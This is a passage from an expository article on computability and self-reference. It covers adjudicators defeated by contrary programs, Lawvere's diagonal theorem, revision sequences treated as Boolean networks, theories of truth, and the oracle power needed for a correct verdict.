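- If a returns "pass", it outputs 0.
- If a never returns a verdict, it runs forever.

To build the program, we define f(y, x) as the outcome of these instructions with y in place of d(a), and apply the recursion theorem. The construction is the same for every a, so an algorithm can carry it out, and nobody has to understand how an adjudicator works to find a program that defeats it. Sifnaios notes that d needs only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they start.

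If the adjudicator returns a verdict on d(a), anyone can confirm the error in finite time by running the adjudicator and then the program. The third case, in which the adjudicator gives no verdict, is harder to confirm, because someone waiting for a verdict may not know whether it is still coming. Sifnaios proves that no algorithm can recognise exactly those adjudicators that give no verdict on their own contrary programs.

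An adjudicator that must return a verdict on every program still fails even if only its verdicts on programs that halt have to be right. The program d(a) halts after either verdict, so the adjudicator has to be right about it, and its verdict is wrong.

Theorem 3.1 implies that halting is undecidable. Suppose an algorithm could determine, for every program, whether it halts. We could use it to build an adjudicator that returns "fail" on every program that does not halt, and runs every other program to see whether it outputs 1. This adjudicator would be total and correct, which contradicts the theorem.

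### What Turing proved in 1936

Textbooks usually credit the undecidability of the halting problem to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the word "halt" does not occur in that paper. Turing's machines are meant to run forever, printing the binary digits of a real number. He called a machine circle-free if it prints infinitely many digits, and first proved that no algorithm can recognise the circle-free machines.

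The proof adapts Cantor's. With an algorithm that decides whether a machine is circle-free, one could list all the circle-free machines and compute a new sequence whose n-th digit differs from the n-th digit printed by the n-th machine. The machine that prints this new sequence would be circle-free, but it could not be on the list.

Turing then showed that no algorithm can tell whether a machine will ever print the symbol 0. Suppose one could. For a given machine p, let p<sub>k</sub> be a copy that prints some other symbol in place of the first k zeros. Let a machine q use the algorithm to test p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub>, p<sub>3</sub> and so on, and print 0 only if it finds one that never prints 0. Then p prints infinitely many zeros exactly if q never prints 0, and the algorithm could determine that by testing q. The same method works for ones, so one could recognise the circle-free machines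 after all.

This argument would fail if the answers came from a source that no machine can compute. The machine q has to run the supposed algorithm, and the algorithm has to judge q, so both must belong to the same class of machines.

Turing's printing problem and the halting problem are easy to translate into each other. One can modify a machine to stop when it prints a certain symbol, or to print a special symbol just before it stops. Hamkins and Nenu therefore think it fair to say that Turing "essentially" proved the undecidability of halting. They trace the familiar proof to Kleene's 1952 textbook and the name "halting problem" to a 1958 book by Martin Davis.

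The familiar proof that no program can decide halting does not need the recursion theorem. It uses a program q that takes another program p as input, runs the supposed halting test to check whether p halts when given its own text, and then does the opposite of what p would do according to the test. Running q on its own text produces the contradiction. Here q receives its text as input, whereas the Python program rebuilds its text without any input.

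### What the gate replaces

The self-query gate replaces two parts of the Python program, the lines that rebuild its text and the adjudicator's code. Sifnaios remarks that the gate makes the recursion theorem a primitive of the language. Theorem 3.1 requires constructing a program that applies the adjudicator to itself. With the gate, the rule for evaluating ASK already specifies this, so the proof does not use the recursion theorem.

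The single text "not ASK" is contrary for every adjudicator because the gate can read any table. Ordinary code must include the adjudicator's instructions, so d has to produce a different program for each algorithm, and the adjudicator has to be computable.

### Why Presburger arithmetic cannot build the program

A sentence of arithmetic needs something like S(d, d) to refer to itself. We take a formula B(x) with a free variable x and substitute the formula's own number for x. The language must be able to express how the number of the resulting sentence depends on the number of B(x). Yanofsky calls the function that takes the formula's number to the sentence's number the key component in arithmetical self-reference.

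A language with both addition and multiplication can describe how a text is encoded as a number and decoded again. Kurt Gödel's method turns a text into a product of prime powers, with one prime for each position. *Self-referential basis of undecidable dynamics* (Prokopenko, Harré and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the symbol 0 has the number 1 and the equals sign has the number 5. The sentence "0 = 0" then gets the number 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430, and factorising 2430 recovers the three symbols in order.

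Presburger arithmetic cannot multiply variables, but numbering texts differently would not help much, because the function grows too fast. Suppose a formula could express that the function takes x to y. Then an automaton with some number k of states would accept exactly the correct pairs of x and y. If y had more than k binary digits beyond the end of x, the automaton would visit some state twice while reading them. Repeating the digits between the two visits would give a longer y that the automaton also accepts for the same x. But each x has only one correct y, so y can have at most k more digits than x.

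Writing a formula's number into the formula adds far more than that. If the alphabet has 20 symbols and we number texts by length and then alphabetically, a formula of 100 symbols has a number with about 130 decimal digits. Once we write this number into the gap, the sentence has about 230 symbols and its number has about 300 digits. For a formula of 1,000 symbols, the number grows from about 1,300 digits to about 3,000. The difference grows with the length of the formula, so no fixed k is large enough.

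### Languages whose programs all halt

A language can be much stronger than Presburger arithmetic and still guarantee that every program halts. If such a language can handle text, it can have a program that prints its own source code, since the two-line Python program that does this never loops. But the language cannot contain an interpreter for itself, in the usual sense of a program interpret(p, x) that takes the number of any program p and an input x and returns the result of running p on x.

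Suppose the language did contain one. If it can also use an input twice and add 1, it contains the program

g(x) = interpret(x, x) + 1.

This is the same construction as Ding and Zhang's u(x, x) + 1. If g has the number c, then g(c) = interpret(c, c) + 1 = g(c) + 1, which is impossible because g always halts. The interpreter therefore cannot belong to the language.

In a general-purpose language, the same equations only show that g runs forever on c. Such a language can also express an interpreter for the always-halting language, and this interpreter halts on every valid program. So every always-halting language of this kind omits some program that always halts.

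The second form of the recursion theorem also fails in these languages, as the example with h adding 1 shows. The first form can still hold because it only involves editing text. Deriving the second form from the first requires running program h(y), which needs an interpreter.

### What counts as an interpreter

In *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (2016), Brown and Palsberg presented an F-omega interpreter that turns a program's code back into the program. The codes given to interpret(p, x) in the proof above are all numbers, but in F-omega, the type of a code depends on the type of the program it represents. A code for a function on numbers therefore has a different type from a code for a number.

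The program g uses x both as the code of a function and as that function's input. If the function takes inputs of type A, then A must be the type of codes for functions that take inputs of type A. In the simplest cases A would have to contain itself, which no finite type can do. The type rules can therefore reject g while accepting the interpreter.

According to Ding and Zhang, Brown and Palsberg placed two conditions on codes. A code must be fully evaluated, so a program cannot serve as its own code, and different programs must have different codes, so a program's result cannot serve as its code. These conditions still allow a trivial interpreter, and Verkleij, in *A study in meta*, describes one that Brown and Palsberg presented before their more elaborate one. The code of a program is the program with a placeholder in front of every step that applies a function to an argument, to stop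 the computation. The interpreter replaces the placeholder with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, so the original program can run.

Andrej Bauer (2016), in *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, found that the conditions allow an interpreter in practically any always-halting language that has numbers and pairs. Bauer constructed one for System T, a small typed language, but admitted to having "abused" the definition and asked for a better one. The difficulty is that a program's code can already contain what the interpreter is supposed to compute. Verkleij gives an extreme example for interpreters that must return the code of a program's result. Each code is a pair of ordinary codes, one for the program and one for its result, so the interpreter only has to look up the second half.

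Bauer also proved that an interpreter for System T becomes impossible if all codes have the same type, such as the type of numbers. Verkleij extends the proof to a broad class of typed languages in which every program halts. Write unquote for the interpreter, and let M be any function from numbers to numbers in the language. Then:

1. Let N be the function that takes a code x and returns M(unquote(x)(x)). The type rules allow this because x has the same type in both places.
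2. Let n be the code of N, and let A be the result of unquote(n)(n).
3. Since unquote(n) is N, A equals N(n), which is M(unquote(n)(n)), or M(A).

So every such function M has a fixed point, a number that it returns unchanged. But the function that adds 1 has none. According to Bauer's further results, the types of codes must be at least as complex as the types of the programs they represent, so numbers are too simple to represent functions in this way.

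Brown and Palsberg (2017), in *Typed Self Evaluation via Intensional Type Functions*, distinguished recognisers, which recover a program from its code, from evaluators, which take a program's code and compute a code for the program's result. Their 2016 interpreter is a recogniser. The interpreter that Ding and Zhang ruled out is an evaluator whose codes all have the same type. So the claim that an always-halting language cannot interpret itself is true for codes of a single type, but not for every reasonable meaning of "interpret".

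### Lawvere's theorem

The step from an interpreter to a fixed point for every M is an instance of a theorem that Lawvere published in 1969. He stated it in category theory, a general language for mathematical structures. Yanofsky restates it with ordinary sets and functions.

Take a table with one row and one column for each member of a set T. The entry f(s, t) in row s and column t belongs to a set Y. Let α be a function that changes every value in Y, as "not" changes yes to no and no to yes. Define g(t) = α(f(t, t)), so that g lists the diagonal entries after α has changed each one. Then g does not match any column. If it matched column t₀, we would have f(t₀, t₀) = g(t₀) = α(f(t₀, t₀)), which is impossible because α changes every value.

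Four famous results fit this scheme:

| Result | Question in row s, column t | What no column matches |
|---|---|---|
| Cantor | Is the number s in the t-th set on a list? | The numbers n that are not in the n-th set |
| Russell | Is the set s a member of the set t? | The sets that are not members of themselves |
| Turing | Does program t halt on the number of program s? | The programs that do not halt on their own number |
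| Tarski | Is formula t true of the number of formula s? | The formulas that are not true of their own number |

In Cantor's case, this means that no list contains every set of whole numbers. Bertrand Russell's paradox shows that the collection in the second row cannot itself be a set. A halting test would let us write a program that halts on exactly the programs in the third row, so no such test exists. Tarski's theorem, that no formula of arithmetic can define which sentences of arithmetic are true, follows similarly, because such a formula would let us build another that holds of exactly the formulas in the last row.

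Yanofsky also proves that the changed entries need not lie on the diagonal, as long as there is at least one in every column, and asks whether such arguments depend on self-reference. Cantor's argument, at least, does not seem to. A list of sets cannot refer to itself, and one can show that the list is incomplete by changing any suitable selection of entries.

The contrapositive of the theorem guarantees fixed points. If the table has a column for every g constructed this way, then every α leaves some value unchanged. Bauer's proof has this form, where T is the set of codes and the interpreter supplies the columns.

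### Text and behaviour

Sifnaios argues that Theorem 3.1 goes beyond Lawvere's scheme because it applies to adjudicators that inspect a program's text, such as the even-odd table. The programs `print(1)` and `print(1+0)` behave identically, but the table can give them different verdicts because one may have an even index and the other an odd one. No function from behaviours to verdicts can describe such an adjudicator. Lawvere's theorem, applied to program behaviours, requires a function that treats identical behaviours identically.

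The restriction appears in Yanofsky's proof of the recursion theorem. The proof uses an operation that maps the behaviour of program n to the behaviour of program h(n). This operation is well defined only if h maps programs with the same behaviour to programs with the same behaviour. The recursion theorem itself has no such condition, because the construction with S(d, d) works directly on indices.

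Kleene proved two recursion theorems. The first concerns transformations of behaviour, and builds a fixed point by applying the transformation repeatedly, starting from a program that never answers. The second, from 1938, concerns program texts. Kavvos (2017), in *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion*, shows that Lawvere's theorem corresponds, in a certain setting, to a very weak form of the first. The same thesis proves a version of Lawvere's theorem for codes of programs, and Sifnaios acknowledges that Theorem 3.1 would fit there. The limitation is therefore in Lawvere's original scheme, not in category theory as a whole.

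A correct verdict on success depends only on what a program does. If an adjudicator gives different verdicts on `print(1)` and `print(1+0)`, one of them is wrong, and no diagonal argument is needed to show it. Theorem 3.1 is more useful when nobody has found such a pair. Any practical program checker reads code, and it may treat two programs differently because of a variable name or an unused line. The function d produces a program that such a checker gets wrong or leaves unanswered, whether or not the checker's verdicts depend on behaviour alone.

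## Repeating the verdict a limited number of times

The contrary program defeats an adjudicator because the verdict must still be correct after the program has read it. We can avoid this by letting programs read an older verdict. We start with a rough table of verdicts, judge each program by what it does when it reads that table, and write the results in a new table. Then we repeat this with the new table. Sifnaios studies this sequence of tables for decidable languages. An algorithm can compute every table in the sequence, but some verdicts never stop changing.

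The gate now takes an input, so ASK(B) returns the verdict on program B. A program may query itself, other programs, or both. The input must be a fixed name, not a variable, so each program can query only the finitely many programs named in its text. In a finite list of programs, a program's position can serve as its name, which lets two short programs name each other.

### How one round works

Write 1 for "pass" and 0 for "fail". The tables are defined as follows:

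1. In round 0, every program has the verdict 0.
2. In each later round, we replace every ASK(q) in a program with the verdict on q from the round before, and evaluate the result. The program's new verdict is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it does not.

Sifnaios uses the opposite coding, in which round 0 gives every program the verdict "pass". This swaps the roles of the two verdicts, but the mathematics is the same.

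Every round is computable because, once constants have replaced the gates, the program belongs to the original decidable language and the original algorithm can judge it. A round 5 verdict depends on the round 4 verdicts for the programs named in the program's text, which depend on verdicts from round 3, and so on down to round 0, where every answer is 0. If a program queries only itself, five rounds take five evaluations.

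Each table is correct about programs that read the previous table, but not necessarily about programs that read the table itself. If we stop after 100 rounds and connect the gates to the last table, the contrary program "not ASK" will again do the opposite of its verdict. Limiting the number of rounds therefore gives definite, computable verdicts, but only about programs that read the previous table.

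A table is correct about the programs that read it if the next round leaves it unchanged. The table for the whole language can never reach this state, because the verdict on the contrary program changes in every round. But the verdicts on many other programs eventually stop changing.

### A network of verdicts

The new verdict on a program is a fixed Boolean function of the old verdicts on the programs it queries. For instance, the first half of the sentence "every number is even, or ASK(B)" is false, so its new verdict is always the old verdict on B. For a sentence that queries three programs, we could find the function by running the decision procedure eight times, once for each combination of the three old verdicts.

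The sequence of tables is therefore a Boolean network, with one bit for each program and an arrow from q to p whenever p queries q. If a program and all the programs it queries, directly or through other programs, number n in total, their verdicts have 2ⁿ possible combinations. As with the feedback circuits, the combinations must eventually repeat, and the transient and period add up to at most 2ⁿ rounds. By running the network until a combination repeats, an algorithm can determine whether a verdict settles on "pass", settles on "fail" or keeps changing. Programs cannot query this classification, because the gate returns only one bit from the previous round.

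For a program that queries only itself, the Boolean function has one input. There are four such functions, and they match the four kinds of program that a gate without input allows.

| Program | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ASK | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not ASK | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The contrary program alternates with period 2, and every other program in the table has period 1. The self-confirming program ASK keeps its starting value and would have stayed at 1 if it had started there in round 0, so its settled verdict depends only on our choice of starting table. Sifnaios concludes that under pure self-query the period is 2 for contrary programs and 1 for all others.

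Two programs that query each other can behave differently. Let A be "ASK(A) if and only if ASK(B)", which succeeds when the two verdicts are the same, and let B be "ASK(A)". If x₁ and x₂ are the verdicts on A and B, the rules are

x₁′ = not (x₁ xor x₂), x₂′ = x₁,

where "xor" means that exactly one of the two is 1.

| Round | x₁ (verdict on A) | x₂ (verdict on B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
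| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

In round 0 the verdicts agree, so A succeeds, but B fails because A's verdict is "fail". In round 1 the verdicts differ, so A fails, but B succeeds. In round 2 the verdicts still differ, and both programs fail. The same three pairs of verdicts then repeat forever, and the mean of x₁ over a cycle is 1/3.

If both programs start with 1 instead, the verdicts never change. They agree, so A succeeds, and A has the verdict "pass", so B succeeds too. The table (1,1) is correct about programs that read it, but the sequence from (0,0) never reaches it. A verdict that keeps changing therefore doesn't prove that no correct verdict exists, although for the contrary program none does.

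If a program's verdict never settles, Sifnaios suggests assigning the program the mean of the verdict's values over the cycle. This mean is 1/2 for the contrary program. Sifnaios leaves open whether reflective oracles always return the same means. For A, the mean would depend on the starting point, since it is 1/3 from (0,0) and 1 from (1,1).

### Which sequences settle

Repeating the verdict eventually gives the right answer for programs whose queries never lead back to themselves. Suppose A is "0 = 0", B is "not ASK(A)" and C is "not ASK(B)". Starting from 0,0,0, the verdicts are 1,1,1 in round 1, 1,0,0 in round 2, and 1,0,1 from round 3 on. Whatever the starting table, the verdict on A is right from round 1, B from round 2 and C from round 3.

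This is a small case of a theorem by François Robert. A finite network whose arrows form no cycle reaches the same final state from every start, in at most as many steps as it has members (Gadouleau, 2023, *Robert's theorem and graphs on complete lattices*). A related result limits the number of consistent tables, which are tables that the next round leaves unchanged. If removing m programs would break every cycle, there are at most 2ᵐ consistent tables. In the pair with period 3, removing A breaks every cycle, so there can be at most two consistent tables, and in fact there is one.

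A network with cycles may settle as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995) gives an example with three sentences, which we can write as programs:

- A is "ASK(B) or ASK(C)".
- B is "ASK(A)".
- C is "not ASK(A)".

The verdicts go from 0,0,0 to 0,0,1, then 1,0,1, then 1,1,0, and stay there. Any other start leads to the same verdicts within three rounds. Informal reasoning agrees with this result. Whatever the verdict on A, either B or C succeeds, so A should pass, and then B should pass and C should fail.

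### How long a cycle can be

The pair with period 3 belongs to a family of networks with very long periods. In the network with three programs, the first program is "ASK(2) if and only if ASK(3)", the second is "ASK(1)" and the third is "ASK(2)". Starting from 000, the verdicts go through 100, 110, 011, 101, 010 and 001 before returning to 000. The only other combination, 111, does not change when the verdicts are updated.

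Engineers call such a network a linear feedback shift register. Each bit moves one place along, and a simple rule computes a new bit at the front. With a suitable rule, an ordinary register of length n stays at all zeros if it starts there, and otherwise cycles through the other 2ⁿ − 1 states. Sifnaios flips the new bit, which swaps the roles of 0 and 1 and puts the all-zero state on the long cycle. This gives networks of n programs with period 2ⁿ − 1 for infinitely many n. A network of 20 such programs would repeat only after 1,048,575 rounds.

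Sifnaios calls this richness "a phenomenon of mutual, not reflexive, query". That is right if "mutual" only means that programs query other programs, but the programs do not have to query each other. Suppose A is the contrary program "not ASK(A)" and B is "ASK(A) if and only if ASK(B)", so A never queries B. If both verdicts start at 0, the verdict on A alternates with period 2, while the verdict on B repeats 0, 1, 1, 0 with period 4.

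*A Structural Complexity Analysis of Synchronous Dynamical Systems* (Eiben, Ganian and colleagues, 2023) extends this pair to a chain of any length, in which each program reads only itself and the one before it. Each additional pair doubles the period, so a chain of 20 programs takes 2,048 rounds to repeat. The period is far shorter than the register's, but it still grows exponentially with the number of programs.

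### Deciding whether a verdict settles

Suppose we are given a complete list of programs that query only each other, and we want to know whether the verdict on the first one eventually stops changing. We can always find out by running the network until it repeats a state, but this may take exponentially many rounds. Sifnaios proves that the problem is PSPACE-complete for networks of circuits.

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve using memory at most polynomial in the length of the input, with no limit on time. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE has an efficient translation into it. The proof therefore has two parts, one for each condition.

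To show that the problem is in PSPACE, consider a list of n programs. The following procedure decides it:

1. Compute 2ⁿ rounds, keeping only the latest table. The verdicts must now have entered their cycle.
2. Record the verdict on the first program.
3. Compute another 2ⁿ rounds, which cover the whole cycle. Answer "no" if the verdict on the first program ever differs from the recorded one, and "yes" otherwise.

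For 60 programs, the procedure has to store 183 bits: 60 for the table, 122 for two 61-bit counters and one for the recorded verdict. It also needs some working space to evaluate the programs. The run could still take decades, as with the 60-bit circuit.

For the other direction, we start with any machine that has a polynomial limit on its memory, and an input to it. We want a network in which the first verdict settles if and only if the machine accepts the input. A list of bits can describe the machine's memory, head position and internal state. The network has one program for each bit, and that program computes the bit's next value from the current values of the bits. One round of verdicts then simulates one step of the machine.

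The network also needs two special programs, Acc and Osc. The verdict on Acc becomes 1 when the machine accepts, and stays at 1. Osc is the program "ASK(Osc) if and only if ASK(Acc)". While the verdict on Acc is 0, Osc behaves like the contrary program and its verdict changes in every round. Once the verdict on Acc is 1, Osc behaves like the self-confirming program and its verdict stops changing. We put Osc first in the list. Its verdict settles if the machine accepts, and keeps changing if the machine rejects the input, gets stuck or runs forever.

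The sequence has to start with 0 for every program, but the machine has to start with its input in memory. Sifnaios therefore adds a small counter that writes the input into the network during the first rounds and then starts the simulation. The whole network is only polynomially larger than the machine's memory, so the translation is efficient.

The list must be explicit. A program of length m can refer to indices as large as 2ᵐ, so a short program may lead to exponentially many others. Their verdicts would not fit in polynomial memory, and the theorem does not cover this case.

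Researchers already knew most of the underlying mathematics. Eiben and colleagues credit Chistikov and colleagues with proving in 2020 that deciding whether a Boolean network settles from a given start is PSPACE-complete. They add that the problem remains PSPACE-complete for networks that are almost trees and whose members each take input from at most three others. It becomes much easier if the network contains no long paths, because this limits the period. Sifnaios's version instead starts from all zeros and concerns a single verdict, which may settle even if others do not.

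PSPACE-completeness does not prove that the problem takes exponential time. Every problem in P, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, is also in PSPACE, and Quanta Magazine (2025) describes the relationship between the two classes as one of the central questions of complexity theory. If the two were equal, a polynomial-time algorithm could decide, without computing all the rounds, whether a verdict settles.

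One might instead ask whether a network has any consistent table. *Most Permissive Semantics of Boolean Networks* (2018) shows that this problem is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that are quick to check. Here the proof is the table itself, and checking it takes one round. A proof that the sequence settles may be much harder to check, because the sequence may take exponentially many rounds to settle.

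Even NP-complete problems do not all need exponential time. The best-known one, 3-SAT, is to determine whether some choice of values makes a certain kind of logical formula true. Many researchers assumed that this takes time exponential in the number of variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that OpenAI refuted this assumption in October 2026. The new algorithm can also determine whether a consistent table exists in networks where no program queries more than a fixed number of others, because such a formula can express a table's consistency. It does not determine whether a sequence of verdicts settles.

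### Revising guesses about truth

Philosophers had applied the same procedure to sentences about truth since 1982, when Hans Herzberger and Anil Gupta independently published what is now called the revision theory of truth. The procedure starts with a hypothesis about which sentences are true, evaluates every sentence under that hypothesis, and uses the results as the next hypothesis. If we read ASK(B) as "B is true", each evaluation is one of the rounds described above. The liar sentence alternates between true and false, and "This sentence is true" keeps its starting value.

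The revision theory considers every starting hypothesis, unlike Sifnaios's sequence, which starts from a single table and so cannot show whether the outcome depends on the start. Gupta and Nuel Belnap, who developed the theory further in a 1993 book, call a sentence categorically true if it eventually stays true whichever hypothesis one starts with. By this standard, "0 = 0" is categorically true, but the self-confirming program has no categorical verdict because its verdict always keeps its starting value. The pair with period 3 has none either, because it cycles if it starts at (0,0) but never changes if it starts at (1,1).

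The theory also continues past all the finite rounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an endless list in which the first sentence is a logical truth and each later one states that the one before it is true. If every sentence starts as false, one more becomes true in each round. A further sentence, "every sentence on the list is true", is false after any finite number of rounds, although it should clearly be true. Gupta and Belnap therefore add a stage after all the finite ones, where every sentence that has settled keeps its value. The further sentence becomes true one step later.

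This additional stage also requires a choice of values for the sentences that have not settled. Herzberger made them false, Gupta at first returned them to their starting values, and Gupta and Belnap later allowed any choice. A finite network of programs does not need such stages because it repeats after finitely many rounds.

The verdicts in an infinite network need not repeat, and Robert's theorem does not apply to it. In an endless list where each program is "not ASK" of the next one, all the verdicts change together in every round, although no program's queries lead back to itself. This list also has a consistent table, in which "pass" and "fail" alternate. Stephen Yablo found an endless list of sentences with no cycle and no consistent table, in which each sentence states that all later ones are false. According to Gadouleau, such a paradox requires infinitely many sentences that each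 involve infinitely many others. A program cannot query infinitely many others if its text has to name each one.

### Kripke's third value

In 1975 Saul Kripke proposed leaving sentences such as the liar without a truth value. One version of this approach, applied to programs, starts with the verdict "undefined" for every program. "Not" leaves an undefined value undefined. "Or" gives "true" if one side is true, even if the other is undefined, and "false" only if both sides are false. We then repeat the rounds as before.

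Under these rules, once a verdict is definite, it never changes. Every round either makes at least one more verdict definite or changes nothing, so a network of n programs settles after at most n rounds, which is much faster than following two-valued verdicts through an exponentially long cycle. The resulting table is a fixed point in which the contrary program and the self-confirming program are both undefined.

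The disadvantage is that more programs end up without a definite verdict. In the example with "ASK(B) or ASK(C)", all three programs start undefined and stay that way, whereas the two-valued rounds gave each the expected verdict. The program "ASK or not ASK" succeeds whichever verdict it reads, but Kripke's rounds leave it undefined too. A variant of the theory avoids this by counting a sentence as true if it is true under every way of filling in the undefined values.

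Gupta and Belnap object that the third value works only if the language cannot express some operations. Suppose the language has a second "not" that turns "undefined" into "true". With this "not", the program "not ASK" succeeds if its verdict is undefined, so the verdict should be "pass". But if the verdict is "pass", the program does not succeed, which is the same contradiction as with the contrary program. The self-query gate avoids this because a program that waits for a missing verdict produces no output, so it cannot react to the verdict's absence.

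Kripke's fixed points are not always unique. For the self-confirming program, the verdicts "pass", "fail" and "undefined" are all consistent. Defenders of the revision theory count this against Kripke's approach, because nothing outside the program determines which of the three is right. Their own theory describes how each starting guess behaves and does not require choosing one verdict.

### Languages that contain their own truth predicate

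Gupta showed in 1982 that a language with ordinary two-valued logic can sometimes refer to its own sentences and contain its own truth predicate, an expression true of exactly the true sentences, without becoming inconsistent. Alfred Tarski had believed this was impossible. If the only sentences that refer to truth in a circular way are the three in the "ASK(B) or ASK(C)" example, exactly one two-valued truth predicate is correct for the whole language. Two are correct if the only such sentence is "This sentence is true", and none is correct if the only such sentence is the liar sentence.

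Salehi's language, where the true sentences have even numbers, also contains correct verdicts on its own sentences. In Gupta's examples, unlike Salehi's, sentences can query verdicts in a circle. The gate rules out such correct verdicts for the whole language because anyone who can write ASK can also write "not ASK". Correct verdicts that programs can read may well exist for a smaller list of programs that doesn't include a contrary program.

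### Paradoxes and their periods

Treating paradoxes as Boolean equations is also older than Sifnaios's paper. *Contextuality* (2020) credits several authors with this idea, starting in 2000. The logician Ming Hsiung combined it with revision sequences. In Hsiung's *Some Open Questions about Degrees of Paradoxes*, a Boolean paradox is a finite set of sentences in which the truth of each is a Boolean function of the truth of the others, and which has no consistent table. The pair with period 3 is not a paradox in this sense, because the table (1,1) is consistent.

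A paradox found by Lan Wen in 2001 also has period 3, but no start makes it settle. As programs, its three sentences are:

- A is "ASK(B) and not ASK(C)".
- B is "not ASK(A), or ASK(C)".
- C is "ASK(A) and ASK(B)".

From 0,0,0 the verdicts go to 0,1,0, then 1,1,0, then 1,0,1, and back to 0,1,0.

The same paradox can have several periods, depending on the starting verdicts. In a liar cycle, the first sentence states that the last one is false, and every other sentence states that the one before it is true. With two sentences, the verdicts follow the same rules as the first feedback circuit described earlier, x′ = not y and y′ = x, and always repeat every four rounds. With three sentences, the verdicts repeat every six rounds if they start at 0,0,0, but every two rounds if they start at 0,1,0.

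Hsiung calls a period primary if it is not a multiple of another period of the same paradox. The cycle of three therefore has the primary period 2, like the liar. In 2017 Hsiung proved that, for any finite set of whole numbers above 1, none of which divides another, one can construct a Boolean paradox with exactly these primary periods. In *Designing Paradoxes* (2022), Hsiung also constructs non-Boolean paradoxes whose truth values change in very irregular ways.

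Sifnaios cites none of this work on truth and describes the paper's result on periods as mainly a translation of known facts about Boolean networks. The paper does add a connection to decidability. Hsiung works in a language with both addition and multiplication, where no algorithm can decide even all the sentences that do not mention truth, so no algorithm can compute a whole round of revision. When the gate extends a decidable language, an algorithm can compute the verdict on any program in any round. In Sifnaios's words, what fails in the limit is "convergence rather than decidability". This is accurate for programs whose queries lead to finitely many others, because an algorithm can find the cycle and report that a verdict never settles. If the queries lead to infinitely many programs, the verdict may never enter a cycle, and Sifnaios leaves open exactly how hard it is to tell whether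 it settles.

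## Judging from a higher level or with more time

A verdict can be both definite and correct if the programs it concerns cannot query it, as with the algorithm that decides Presburger arithmetic with a gate to the even-odd table. This is harder to arrange for general-purpose code, because a program can contain a copy of any algorithm that might judge it. A correct judge of such code must therefore use something the programs lack, and Sifnaios determines exactly how much it needs.

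### Programs with an oracle

An oracle is a source of answers that a program can consult without computing them. Formally, it is a set X of whole numbers. We add to an ordinary programming language an instruction that tests whether a number n belongs to X and returns the right answer in a single step. A program's text does not specify X, so the same program, with the same index, can behave differently with different oracles. For example, "if 7 is in X, print 1" prints 1 if X is the set of odd numbers, but not if X is the set of even numbers.

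An oracle for the even numbers adds no power, since a program could do the division itself, but an oracle for the halting problem adds a great deal. With it, a program could determine in one step that the search for positive integers satisfying a³ + b³ = c³ never ends.

One oracle is at least as powerful as another if a program that consults the first can work out every answer the second gives. An adjudicator is a table of answers, so we can treat it as an oracle and compare its power with that of other oracles.

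The Turing jump of X, written X′, is the set of indices of all programs that halt when run with oracle X. If X is empty, X′ has the same power as the ordinary halting problem. X′ is always more powerful than X. To decide from X′ whether n is in X, we write a program that halts if n is in X and loops otherwise, then check whether its index is in X′. But no program with oracle X can decide X′, because the proof that no program can decide halting still works when all programs consult the same oracle.

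### The price of a correct verdict

According to Theorem 6.1 of Sifnaios's paper, the weakest correct adjudicator for all programs with oracle X has exactly the power of X′. The proof has two halves, and both only require editing programs:

1. The jump is enough. To judge a program p, we write a second program that runs p, halts if p outputs 1, and otherwise loops forever. We then look up the second program in X′. If it halts, the verdict on p is "pass", and if not, it is "fail".
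2. Nothing weaker is enough. Suppose we have a correct adjudicator and want to know whether a program q halts. We write a program that runs q, ignores its output and then prints 1. This program succeeds exactly if q halts, so the verdict on it answers the question. A correct adjudicator therefore answers every question about X′.

Since X′ is more powerful than X, no program with oracle X can be a total and correct adjudicator for all such programs.

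Only the "fail" verdicts require the jump. An algorithm can list all successful ordinary programs by running more and more programs for longer and longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives Emil Post's 1944 theorem that a set is decidable if one algorithm can list its members and another can list everything outside it. To decide whether an item is in the set, we run both algorithms and wait for it to appear on one of the lists. Since no algorithm can decide which ordinary programs succeed, none can list the ones that fail.

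If only two verdicts were possible, each X would have just one correct table. Sifnaios speaks of a weakest adjudicator because adjudicators in the paper may return any number, where 1 means "fail" and every other number means "pass". A correct adjudicator can then hide extra information in its choice of number. For example, copies of `print(1)` that differ only in their number of blank lines form an endless list of programs that succeed with any oracle. The adjudicator may return 2 on the n-th copy if n belongs to some set A, and 0 if it does not. Every verdict is still right, but the table now also reveals A. Sifnaios uses this trick to show that correct adjudicators exist at every level of power from X′ upwards.

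The theorem's wording, that a function judges correctly "if and only if" it is at least as powerful as X′, is too loose because a function with that much power can still judge incorrectly. For example, reversing every verdict of a correct adjudicator gives a table that is equally powerful but wrong about every program. The proof supports only the narrower claims above.

The price of one jump also applies only to general-purpose languages, not to decidable ones such as Presburger arithmetic.

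### Why a halting oracle does not end the problem

Suppose programs can query a halting oracle. One of them, `judge`, can then correctly decide whether any ordinary program halts, where "ordinary" means that the program makes no oracle queries. We can still write a program that runs `judge` on itself and does the opposite of the verdict, but that program contains `judge`'s oracle query, so it isn't ordinary. An error about it doesn't count against `judge`, which only has to be right about ordinary programs, and none of those can contain `judge`.

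Judging programs that query the halting oracle requires a stronger oracle. For any number n, an ordinary program can search for two primes above n that differ by 2, and the halting oracle can determine whether the search ends. A second program can try n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, querying the oracle about each search, and print 1 if it finds an n with no such pair above it. It prints 1 exactly if there are only finitely many such pairs. The halting oracle does not cover this second program, because the program consults the oracle. The jump of the halting oracle does cover it, but judging programs that consult this new oracle requires another jump.

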